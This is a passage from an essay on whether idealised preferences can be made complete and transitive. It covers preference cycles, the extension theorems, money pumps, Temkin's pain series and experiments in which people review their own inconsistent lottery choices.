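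Then he adds a fourth preference, for being a baker over being a carpenter. This joins the end of the chain to its start, so A is above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A. All four steps are strict, and no ranking can agree with all of them. Four different rankings agree with three:

| Ranking, best first | Preference it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D over A |
| B, C, D, A | A over B |
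| C, D, A, B | B over C |
| D, A, B, C | C over D |

Each life comes first in one of these rankings and last in another, so we can't choose a ranking by counting the preferences it contradicts. We also can't blame the preference that came last, because if Omar had added B over C to his first two preferences and never added D over A, he would have had a good ranking with A at the top. The conflict comes from all four preferences together, and any method for repairing them needs some further reason to give one up.

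### How much the data settle

Even without a conflict, the data may settle little about how to rank the options. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, uses a result that Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller published in 1941. The strict rankings that extend a finite partial order all agree only on the comparisons already in that partial order. In Omar's case, the six rankings all agree only on his two original preferences.

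The same is true when we allow ties and infinite sets of options. Suppose someone's preferences are transitive and b is not at least as good as a. By a corollary of Suzumura's theorem in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), some complete and transitive extension then ranks a strictly above b. If a is not at least as good as b either, the corollary also gives an extension that ranks b strictly above a. Neither extension contradicts anything the person has told us.

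A trustee could therefore toss a coin to decide whether Omar's life as an actor ranks above his life as a carpenter, work out what follows, and toss again for the next undecided pair. The resulting ranking would be transitive and complete, and would agree with all his preferences. So meeting the three conditions is not enough to make a ranking Omar's own. Sometimes his data do determine the whole ranking, but only if they include a preference between every pair of neighbours in it, because a preference between neighbours can't be inferred from a chain through a third life. His first three preferences happened to include every such pair. If he had instead preferred acting to each of the other three lives, six strict rankings of the four lives would have remained possible, as many as after his first two preferences.

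But a trustee may not need the whole ranking. Ertemel shows that an option can come first on a menu, in some strict extension, exactly when nothing else on the menu beats it. Given Omar's first two preferences, only acting and carpentry could come first. If he told us he preferred acting to carpentry, three rankings would remain, all with acting at the top. That would be enough to choose a life for him, though if he couldn't act, we wouldn't know whether he should become a baker or a carpenter.

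### Reading choices as weak preferences

The test also depends on which comparisons count as strict. In Suzumura's version, a preference for A over B is strict whenever the data contain no preference for B over A. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, list weak and strict preferences separately, so "A is at least as good as B" can leave open whether A is better.

If Omar's four preferences came from forced choices, we could read them as weak, as with the kidney cases. His cycle would then contain no strict preferences, and ranking all four lives as equal would be consistent with all his choices.

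A modeller can always meet the three conditions by never treating any preference as strict, because universal indifference is transitive and complete, and will then fit any data. But universal indifference is useless for making decisions, and it contradicts Omar's statement that he *would rather* be a carpenter than a doctor.

### Luce's cups of coffee

Every preference in Omar's cycle was strict. A single strict preference can rule out every ranking, even if the person is indifferent in all their other comparisons.

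Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, on the grounds that people can't detect every difference in utility. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes his example, in which someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, each cup after that contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she still prefers the first cup to the last.

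Her 400 indifferences link the first cup to the last, and her one strict preference between those two cups completes a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can agree with all 401 comparisons. A test that looked only for cycles of strict preferences would have missed this. Bossert connects Suzumura's condition with the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that leaves her worse off in her own judgement. The coffee drinker would swap the first cup for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last, because she is indifferent at each step. She would then pay to get the first cup back.

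One response is that her indifference comes from the limits of her palate. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed how to represent preferences like hers, at least for finite sets, with a utility function and a threshold. She prefers one cup to another only if its utility is higher by more than the threshold. For instance, if utility falls by 1 with each cup and the threshold is 50, she prefers the first cup to the fifty-second but not to the fifty-first.

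The numbers underlying the threshold give a complete and transitive ranking, in which every cup is slightly better than the next. That seems a sensible account of someone who likes her coffee less sweet, yet it contradicts all 400 of her indifferences to keep one preference. We could instead contradict only one comparison by drawing a line between, say, the 200th cup and the 201st, and ranking the cups on each side as equal to one another. This fits the data far better, but the line falls between two cups that taste the same to her, and we could have drawn it in 399 other places. If we simply count contradictions, we will prefer this arbitrary line to the sensible ranking.

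A modeller who uses corrected coverage could remove the conflict by deciding in advance to set aside any indifference between options that the person can't tell apart. Strict coverage doesn't allow this, because the person really is indifferent each time we ask.

### Firm judgements that neither option ranks higher

The extension theorems fill every preference gap, whatever its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases: the person has a preference that she would discover by thinking harder, she could settle the matter in more than one way, or nothing would settle it. The gap looks the same in the data in all three cases. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav proposes a method that ranks every such pair regardless, because it is meant to produce a complete ranking.

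Filling in a missing comparison between the two jobs is harmless if Nora has never thought about them. But if she has considered them and concluded that neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal, every complete ranking conflicts with her judgement, whether or not such judgements are ever right. The conflict takes the form of a cycle.

Her judgement amounts to denying both that A is at least as good as B and that B is at least as good as A. If the ranking must be complete, the first denial implies that B is strictly better than A, and the second that A is strictly better than B, which is a cycle.

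This cycle goes away if we give up completeness, because a partial order can leave the two jobs unranked while staying transitive and keeping all of her data. Giving up completeness doesn't remove Omar's cycle, because his four preferences rule out every transitive ranking, even an incomplete one.

A single denial causes a milder problem. Suppose Nora says only that the city job is not at least as good as the one abroad. She may prefer the job abroad, or she may find the two impossible to compare. A complete ranking can match what she said only by putting the job abroad higher, so it may include a preference she doesn't have.

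### Choices that change with the menu

Some of the data are choices from longer menus, and these can conflict even when no two of the person's statements about pairs do. Suppose a diner chooses between two bottles of wine, one at £20 and one at £30, and orders the cheaper one. On another evening the list also has a bottle at £60, and she orders the £30 one because she likes to buy something in the middle.

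If each order shows that she strictly prefers what she bought to everything else on the list, she prefers the £20 bottle to the £30 one and the £30 bottle to the £20 one. No ranking is consistent with both orders, although the bottles haven't changed.

Ertemel gives the general condition for a person who picks one option from every possible menu. Her choices fit a single strict ranking if and only if they are *path independent*, meaning that splitting a menu in two, picking from each part and then choosing between those two picks always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu. If the diner's longer list is split into the two cheaper bottles and the £60 one, she picks the £20 bottle from the first part and then chooses between it and the £60 bottle. But she orders the £30 bottle from the whole list, so her choices are not path independent.

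Real records usually cover only some menus, and a person may find several options on a menu acceptable. Bossert describes a condition for this case that Marcel Richter proved in 1971. If a chain of choices shows that an option on a menu is at least as good as everything else on it, the person must find that option acceptable. The diner's order from the longer list shows that the £30 bottle is at least as good as the £20 one, so she should also find it acceptable on the shorter list. If she does, and ordered the cheaper bottle only because she had to pick one, a ranking that treats the two as equal fits both evenings. If she would have refused the £30 bottle, no complete and transitive ranking fits.

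niplav lists preferences that depend on the set of options among those that a diagram of arrows can't represent. The diner's preferences are of this kind. An arrow between two bottles stays the same whatever else is on the list, so it can't show that the diner's comparison of them depends on the other options.

We can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, so that "the £30 bottle when it is the most expensive" and "the £30 bottle when it is in the middle" count as different options. For this diner, that fairly describes what she cares about. But if we allow a new description for every menu, no two choices can conflict. The model will then fit her past orders perfectly, but we can't use it to work out what to order from a list she hasn't seen.

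### Infinite sets of options

Lives differ in length, income and many other things that can vary by any amount, so a model of a person's preferences may have to cover infinitely many options. The layer method then fails. If a longer life is always better and lives can be any length, then for every life there is a better one, so there is no top layer to start from.

Both theorems remain true for infinite sets, but they are proved differently. If transitive preferences leave a pair unranked, we can rank that pair either way and add whatever comparisons follow without creating a forbidden cycle. So transitive preferences that can't be extended in this way must already be complete. To prove that such preferences exist, mathematicians use Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma doesn't give a way to find them, which is why *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in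 economic and game theories* (2017) calls Szpilrajn's theorem "not constructive". A trustee could therefore know that some ranking fits all the data and still have no procedure for writing one down.

The theorems also guarantee only completeness and transitivity. Economists often want preferences to be *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. Suppose Nora could divide her week between the city and her mother's town in any proportion, and she would rather spend the whole week in either place than half in each. Her two preferences contain no cycle, so an ordering extension exists. But no convex ranking fits them, because the divided week is a mixture of two options she prefers to it. Quah and Tang give a test, stricter than Suzumura's, for whether a set of preferences has a complete, transitive and convex extension.

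A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a utility function. Georg Cantor's work in the 1890s, which Suzuki cites, extends this to any set of options that we can list as a first, a second, a third and so on, even if the list never ends. In the finite case we scored each option by counting the options it was at least as good as. With an endless list that count may be infinite, so we give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An option's score is then the sum of the weights of the options it is at least as good as. This sum never exceeds 1, and the rest of the proof is the same.

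However, if the options form an infinite set too large to list, a ranking of them can be complete and transitive without having a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the standard example, a lexicographic ranking, to Gérard Debreu. Such a ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose Priya prefers any option that gives her more time with her daughter, however small the difference, and considers pay only when the time is exactly equal. Her preferences are complete and transitive.

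Suppose a utility function did represent them, and that time can be any number of hours between 0 and 10, including numbers such as π. For each number of hours, take one option with low pay and one with high pay. The high-pay option has the larger utility, and the interval between the two utilities contains a fraction. Intervals for different numbers of hours can't overlap, because an option with more time and low pay still beats one with less time and high pay. Each number of hours would therefore have a fraction of its own. But we can list all the fractions one after another, and Cantor proved that we can't list all the numbers between 0 and 10, so there are too few fractions for such a utility function to exist.

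Rounding removes the difficulty. If we measure Priya's time in whole minutes and her pay in whole pounds, and her pay is always below a million pounds, we can score each option by multiplying the minutes by a million and adding the pounds. These scores put all her options in the right order.

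## Transitivity, and what people do with their own inconsistent choices

Suzumura's theorem rules out a complete and transitive ranking for anyone whose preferences contain a cycle with a strict step. Some people have such cycles, so anyone who wants idealised preferences to be transitive has to hope that better information and more careful thought would remove them. One reason for this hope is the argument that cyclic preferences lose people money, and that a clear-headed person would notice this. The other comes from experiments in which people review their own inconsistent choices and decide whether to change them.

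### The money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first version of the argument in 1955. Carlsmith's Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, can illustrate it with prices. Suppose she holds a ticket to Los Angeles, and each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay up to $15 to act on it. A trader makes her three offers, one after another:

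1. He will swap her Los Angeles ticket for one to San Francisco if she adds $10. She prefers San Francisco, so she accepts.
2. He will swap San Francisco for New York if she adds $10. She prefers New York, so she accepts.
3. He will swap New York for Los Angeles if she adds $10. She prefers Los Angeles, so she accepts.

Francene now has her original ticket and $30 less. Nobody deceived her about the tickets, and she wanted to make every trade. But she would rather have the ticket and the $30 than the ticket alone, so she is worse off by her own standards, and the trader can start again.

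The argument assumes that she decides on each trade by comparing only the two tickets. Suppose instead that she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as she turns one down. She can then reason backwards. If she held the New York ticket, she would accept the third offer and end up with Los Angeles, $30 poorer. So the second offer gives her a choice between keeping San Francisco and ending up with Los Angeles. She prefers San Francisco, so she will refuse the offer. That makes the first offer a choice between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and she accepts it. She has paid $10 for a ticket she prefers to her old one, and the trader gets no more money from her.

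Foresight doesn't protect Francene from a more persistent trader, as Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose the trader will visit exactly three times. Each time he will offer her, for $10, the ticket she prefers to the one she is holding, even if she refused him the time before. On the third visit she will accept, because she has no later trades to worry about. On the second visit, she knows that if she is holding San Francisco, refusing will leave her with New York and accepting will leave her with Los Angeles, which she prefers. The same reasoning applies to the other two tickets, so she will accept on the second visit too. On the first visit, then, refusing leads to New York with $20 gone, and accepting leads to Los Angeles with $30 gone. She would pay up to $15 to have Los Angeles instead of New York, and here it costs only $10 more, so she accepts even though she foresees the whole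 loss.

She could decide before the first visit to refuse every trade, and so keep both her ticket and her money. Philosophers call this resolute choice. But on the third visit she would have to turn down a trade she wants, even though no further trades will follow it. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that anyone defending cyclic preferences against a money pump will almost certainly have to say that people ought sometimes to choose against their preferences. This is awkward for a trustee, who wanted to know Francene's preferences in order to act on them.

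Handfield also raises a problem that Francene would face even if she avoided traders. Transitivity guarantees that a finite set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other. If Francene could take any one of the three tickets, she would prefer one of the others to whichever she took. A trustee choosing among Nora's three jobs has the same problem.

### Describing the options more finely

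Another reply is that some apparent cycles are not cycles. John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He thinks this only when mountaineering is the alternative. So we can treat "staying at home" and "staying at home having turned down the mountains" as different options, and then Maurice's preferences no longer form a cycle.

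Francene can say the same only if she can explain why having turned down New York makes a trip to Los Angeles better, because her Los Angeles ticket at the end of the three trades differs from the one at the start only in what she gave up to get it. Otherwise, the longer description just gives the same trip two names. As with the diner who orders the middle bottle of wine, we could remove every conflict this way if we allowed any difference to count. Broome's remedy is to distinguish two options only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Someone then has to judge which preferences are rational, and subjectivists about well-being had hoped to avoid such judgements.

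### From a year of agony to a mild ache

Francene might well drop one of her preferences once she noticed the cycle, since none of them seems very important. But Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued in the 1990s that some cycles consist of judgements that people still find compelling after careful thought.

Their best-known cases involve a series of pains, say fifty. The first is a year of agony. Each of the others is slightly milder than the one before but lasts twice as long, and the fiftieth is a mild ache. Most people judge each pain to be worse than the one before it, because a slight drop in intensity doesn't seem to make up for suffering twice as long. But most people also judge that the mild ache, however long it lasts, is better than the year of agony. Together these judgements form a cycle of fifty strict preferences.

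This cycle resembles the one formed by Luce's cups of coffee, but the limits of perception can't explain it. Someone comparing neighbouring pains can tell which is more intense and which is longer, and has a reason for her preference.

Defenders of transitivity reject one of the fifty judgements. Some reject the last, that the ache is better than the agony. By the end of the series the ache lasts 2⁴⁹ years, or about 563 trillion, which nobody can imagine. When we try, we probably imagine a mild ache that lasts for a week or a year and judge that it isn't so bad. If so, full information would remove the cycle, although it is hard to see how anyone could grasp such a length of time.

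Others reject one of the steps. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003 that part of the argument's appeal rests on a mathematical mistake. For any pain, there is plausibly *some* slightly milder but longer pain that is worse. But a series of such steps may never get from agony to a mild ache, because the steps may have to become smaller and smaller.

A simple formula shows how. Suppose a pain of intensity *i* that lasts *t* years has a badness of *i* × *t*/(1 + *t*). The badness rises with duration but never reaches *i*, so a slightly milder pain can always be worse if it lasts long enough, provided its intensity is greater than the first pain's badness. Yet a pain of intensity 1 never has a badness above 1, while a year of pain at intensity 50 has a badness of 25. The formula gives every pain a number, so it can't produce a cycle. Across the fifty pains, with intensity falling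 by 1 and duration doubling each time, the badness goes from 25 to 32.7, 38.4, 41.8, 43.3 and 43.6, and then back down to 43.3. Under this formula, each of the first five steps leads to a worse pain, but the sixth, from 32 years at intensity 45 to 64 years at intensity 44, leads to a slightly less bad one.

We need not accept this formula, and it seems arbitrary that the series should turn at the sixth step. But it shows that someone can have transitive preferences and still hold that more of a slightly milder pain can always be worse. The cycle requires the stronger claim that each of the 49 steps, at its fixed size, makes things worse. It is uncertain whether a well-informed person would accept that claim, since she would need to know what it is like to suffer for centuries.

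A psychological explanation of the cycle also counts against it. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. If people comparing neighbouring pains ignore intensity and think only about duration, they will leave out 49 small differences that add up to the difference between agony and a mild ache. On this account, the cycle comes from a useful shortcut that a careful reasoner wouldn't rely on.

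### Whether value depends on the comparison

Temkin thinks that people who make all fifty judgements may not be mistaken. He holds that value is "essentially comparative", meaning roughly that how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. Duration may matter a great deal when we compare two agonies, but hardly at all when we compare agony with a mild ache. If different factors are relevant to different comparisons, we have no reason to expect the results to form a single order.

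Handfield uses two invented relations to separate this view from the claim that betterness is intransitive. In one, a person is "more fleepish" than another if she is at least two inches taller, and two people are unranked if their heights are closer than that. No one has a degree of fleepishness on her own, because it exists only in comparisons, but the relation is transitive. So value could be comparative in this sense without any cycles.

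The other relation is being "more ertnog". If two people's heights differ by two inches or more, the taller is more ertnog; otherwise the heavier is. Suppose Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, Beth is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and Cath is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Ann is more ertnog than Beth, and Beth is more ertnog than Cath, because in each pair the heights are within two inches and the first woman is heavier. But Cath is more ertnog than Ann, because she is two inches taller. The relation is therefore cyclic, and it has the same structure as the pain series, with weight in place of duration and height in place of intensity. Yet each comparison depends only on the two women compared, not on which other options are available.

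Temkin also suggests that the alternatives available affect which outcome is better. Handfield replies that we should then ask whether betterness is transitive given a fixed set of alternatives. Temkin's examples don't show that it isn't, because he changes the set with each comparison. He compares A with B when only those two are available, then B with C when only those two are, and so on. When all three are available, a consistent ranking may exist, though it will sometimes reverse a verdict we reached about a pair.

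Temkin objects that this weaker kind of transitivity is of little use. Someone who learns on one occasion that apples are better than bananas, and on another that bananas are better than carrots, can't infer that apples are better than carrots when the shop has a different selection. Handfield accepts this but thinks it much less damaging than having no best option among those available.

The drawback is larger for idealised preferences than Handfield's example suggests. A trustee could still rank Nora's three jobs, as long as she knew they were the only ones on offer. But she couldn't build the ranking from Nora's pairwise comparisons, and it might change if a fourth job came up. The model would need a separate utility function for every set of options.

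Handfield argues that if outcomes have no degree of goodness of their own, we probably have to give up either transitivity or the assumption that any two outcomes are comparable. He would give up comparability, partly because many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable. At some step in the pain series, neither pain would then be worse than the other, and the two wouldn't be equally bad either, so a preference gap would replace the cycle.

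### A cycle with small sums of money

Few people have settled views about trillions of years of pain. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give a more ordinary example of a cycle that someone might defend. It uses three lotteries, all decided by the same draw:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €24 | €5 | €5 |
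| Second | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone hates finding out that she would have done better with the lottery she turned down. She may choose the second lottery over the first, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, and the third over the second, to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. But she may also choose the first over the third, to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. In a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, which used half these amounts in pounds, 21 of 100 people made exactly these choices.

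We could say that she made an error, or that she cares about regret and chose accordingly. If she cares about regret, taking the first lottery over the second is a different prospect from taking it over the third, much as staying at home differed for Maurice depending on the alternative. We can't tell from her choices alone which description is right, but we can show her the cycle and see what she does.

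### Letting people correct themselves

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave some hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, and Savage's answers broke one of the axioms of his own theory. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answers, and he later wrote, "I have corrected an error". Experimenters have since tested whether other people react the same way. In 1969, for example, Amos Tversky reported that students often made intransitive choices but endorsed transitivity when he pointed out the inconsistency.

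Nielsen and Rehbeck designed the best-known modern version for *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They recruited 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to one of their decisions. In the first of three stages, participants looked at a series of rules for making choices, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have a computer apply it for them or to choose for themselves. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.

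Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked lotteries where they expected people to break the rules. Finally, they showed each participant every conflict between a rule she had selected and her choices. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was.

Most participants (83%) selected transitivity. To check that people weren't just agreeing to any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity gives C to someone who has chosen A over B and B over C, and only 11% selected it. But 43% of those who selected transitivity broke it at least once. Across all six rules, people who had selected a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

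The next table shows how participants resolved the conflicts. Each row covers one rule, and the figures are percentages of all conflicts with that rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit | Made changes but still in conflict, or did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a favourite among three stays the favourite when one of the others goes | 63 | 19 | 2 | 78 | 2 |
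| Consistency: the same question gets the same answer | 52 | 13 | 0 | 79 | 8 |
| Branch independence: swapping one shared part of two lotteries for another changes nothing | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both changes nothing | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Dominance: a lottery with better chances at every level of prize wins | 194 | 49 | 21 | 29 | 1 |

People who had broken transitivity usually changed their lottery choices to restore it and hardly ever gave up the rule. In 22 conflicts with the opposite rule, participants gave that rule up half the time and never changed their lottery choices to fit it. So they weren't changing their choices to fit just any rule the experimenters showed them.

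However, 41 conflicts is a small number, and *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found other reasons for caution. The original analysis treated each choice as independent, although many came from the same person, and gave more weight to rules that had more questions. With those problems corrected, participants still selected the sensible rules far more often than their opposites. But they were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

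Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people. They tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, because so few people select the opposite of transitivity that a comparison would have been difficult. Participants who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real but much smaller than in the laboratory, and we can't tell from the new data whether the result for transitivity would shrink as well.

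They also noticed that in two of the three sets of lotteries in the original transitivity questions, one lottery was plainly better than the others on both average payout and risk. People rarely formed a cycle in those sets, and those who did were probably just not paying attention, so it isn't surprising that they corrected themselves. The pain series and the regret lotteries are harder cases, because a person can give a reason for every step.

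### When people stand by their violations

Herweg and colleagues built their experiment around such cases. They used lotteries in which a wish to avoid regret gives people a reason to break a rule, and in the main part of the experiment the display showed what each lottery would have paid on the same draw. They also changed the procedure by leaving out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and by calling each rule a "choice assistant". At the end, every participant reviewed all her choices, whether or not they conflicted with a rule.

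In the main sample of 237 people in Bonn, 68% wanted the transitivity assistant, and 28% violated transitivity at least once. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the assistant and choosing consistently with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the assistant and still violating transitivity. Of the violations that met either definition, 73% were intentional.

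Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had selected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. This restriction makes sense for studying whether people live up to their own standards, but to find out whether everyone's idealised preferences would be transitive, we also have to count the people who never selected transitivity.

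The word "intentional" may also be too strong. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let a computer apply it for her. If she then broke the rule by accident, failed to see on the review screen why it mattered, and left her choices unchanged, she would count as an intentional violator. In about 90% of cases participants didn't change their minds about an assistant between the first stage and the last, which might reflect conviction or tiredness. But people with intentional violations changed their minds 29% of the time, against 3% for people with mistakes, so some of them had evidently thought about it.

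Herweg and colleagues could classify fewer than half of their participants. They report that 52% of those they classified broke at least one of four rules intentionally, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 24% never broke any. The intentional group is therefore about 23% of all participants.

An experiment published in 2023 gave people arguments instead of rules. It repeated a small 1974 study by Tversky and Paul Slovic on Savage's sure-thing principle, which states that if two gambles have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. The 147 participants made their choices and then read an argument for the other side. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to breaking it in the way that Allais had defended, so the overall rate of violations stayed at about 41%.

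The sure-thing principle is more controversial than transitivity, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers for cycles. But the experiment shows that what people conclude on reflection can depend a lot on which arguments they consider. Savage's argument moved people towards his principle, and Allais's moved others away from it. If an idealised person is one who has heard the best arguments, it matters whether she has heard both sides, and perhaps in which order.

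### Cycles in retirement plans

The experiment closest to what idealisers have in mind is a survey on retirement saving. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) explicitly aimed to bring people nearer to the choices they would make with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning, and they cite Railton's theory among others. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between investment plans, involving large hypothetical sums, that would fix how much they could spend each year after the age of 65. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure.

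Before the choices began, the researchers described a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half of the returning students said they could imagine feeling that way, and many of them went on to make such choices themselves. The returning students' initial choices contained 38.1% of the possible cycles.

When a student's choices formed a cycle, Benjamin and colleagues showed her the options together and asked whether she wanted to rank them, with a box to tick if she did not. Students agreed to rank them about 73% of the time, and by the end of the second session only 5.3% of the possible cycles remained.

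That is a large drop, but the procedure made some of it inevitable. A student who agreed to rank the options had to give each one a different number, and the researchers then changed her pairwise choices to match. A numbered list can't contain a cycle, so the result shows that most people are willing to rank their options when asked, but not that they reconsidered each comparison and found the cycle gone.

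Of the students who refused to rank the options, 46% said they didn't know which they preferred, 15% said the options were all equally good, and 14% said ranking them was too hard. Some of these students may have had preference gaps, and chosen between the options originally only because each question required an answer. An observer who saw only those original choices would have recorded a cycle of strict preferences.

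Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether students would make the same choice when the same investment appeared in two different forms. When asked to reconsider, the students could keep both choices, change either one, or change both. They made inconsistent pairs consistent 46% of the time. They changed only 2% of the pairs that were already consistent, so the invitation to reconsider wasn't enough by itself to make them change their answers.

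The students may still have wanted to look consistent, since the screen for a conflicting pair pointed out the conflict. But some students chose more or less cautiously depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe investment, which shouldn't matter under expected utility theory. This kind of inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2% of the possible cases) as at the beginning (13.9%), although students had the same opportunity to remove it as the others. If they had only wanted to look consistent, they would presumably have removed it too.

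When students revised a pair of choices, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms, but the difference matters for a theory of idealised preferences. A student who corrects a mistake has found out what she preferred all along, while a student who changed her mind has a new preference, which she might not have formed if the questions had come in another order.

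### Consistent, but consistent about what?

If reflection reveals a ranking that a person already has, she should arrive at roughly the same ranking each time she reflects. As a rough test of this, we can use Benjamin and colleagues' comparison of each returning student's choices in the first and second sessions. Before any revision, 68.1% of the choices matched, compared with 72.2% after revision. For students who saw the same sums of money both times, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%.

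The increase is statistically clear, so people weren't revising their answers at random, but it is small compared with the fall in cycles. Students removed most of their cycles in each session, yet more than a fifth of their final choices differed between sessions even when the sums were the same. The habit of avoiding cycles didn't last either. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, rose to 0.8 when the students returned, and then fell to 0.2. The procedure seems to have mostly corrected particular sets of answers, and done less to change how people chose.

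This matters for Nora because each way of breaking her cycle leads to a different job. It would help to know whether people who share a cycle tend to give up the same preference, and whether one person gives up the same preference each time. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to compare the original and revised lotteries in detail, so their percentages show how often people restored transitivity but not which choice they gave up. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers someone who accepts transitivity, discovers a cycle in her preferences, and also believes that some options really are better than others. It assumes that her revisions should be sensitive to those beliefs. If Nora had such beliefs about the three jobs, they could guide her, but subjectivists can't tell her to look for an independent answer.

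The experiments also test only one part of idealisation. Participants could see all the prizes and probabilities from the start, so the researchers gave them no new information about the options, only a second look and, in some cases, an explanation of a rule. The results are therefore evidence about whether sound reasoning removes cycles, but hardly about whether full information does. Nora's cycle might disappear if she learned that the job abroad was lonely, or that her mother was moving away, and we can't learn from lottery experiments how often such information would remove a cycle.

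The reflection was also short. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, with an average of six conflicts to review, and some participants seem to have got tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they met a conflict with a given rule and 65% the last time. An idealised person wouldn't get bored, so they would probably have resolved some of the remaining conflicts. But we can't assume that cleverer or more thoughtful people always move towards the axioms. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence test online with 500 people, those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to fit the rule as to give up the rule. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

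### Handing the choice to someone else

Even if people can't make their own choices transitive, they might want someone else to do it for them. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, an earlier version of the Bonn paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) ask whether people who break the axioms would prefer to delegate to someone who makes rational decisions on their behalf. If they would, a trustee who imposed transitivity on Nora would have some claim to be doing what she wanted.

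In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, over 85% of the participants who broke a rule had earlier asked for the computer to apply it for them. The share was lower in Bonn, where Herweg and colleagues' figures imply that about two thirds of those who broke transitivity had asked for the transitivity assistant, almost the same share as among those who didn't break it.

But these people agreed to delegate before they had made their lottery choices, so they didn't know whether or how they would break the rule. People also delegate decisions for many reasons. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, gave almost 600 online investors the option of letting a previous investor choose a lottery for them. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivial choices, which suggests that many wanted someone else to take the blame if things went badly. The low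 take-up of the opposite rules in Ohio shows that people won't delegate to just any rule, but it doesn't show how often people delegated to the other rules because they endorsed them.

The delegate in these experiments was also much more limited than a trustee. The transitivity rule takes two of a person's choices as given and fills in the third, so for someone whose choices form a cycle, the result depends on which two she makes first. Suppose Francene lets the rule decide her last comparison. If she first chooses New York over San Francisco and San Francisco over Los Angeles, the rule gives her New York over Los Angeles, and New York comes first. If she starts with San Francisco over Los Angeles and Los Angeles over New York, San Francisco comes first. If she starts with Los Angeles over New York and New York over San Francisco, Los Angeles comes first. She can sincerely want her preferences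 to be transitive, and want someone else to make them so, without saying anything about where she would like to go.

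## Completeness and options that resist comparison

Some of the students in the retirement survey refused to rank their investment plans because they didn't know which they preferred. More information might have helped them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of preference gap, and how much it could help depends on which kind they had.

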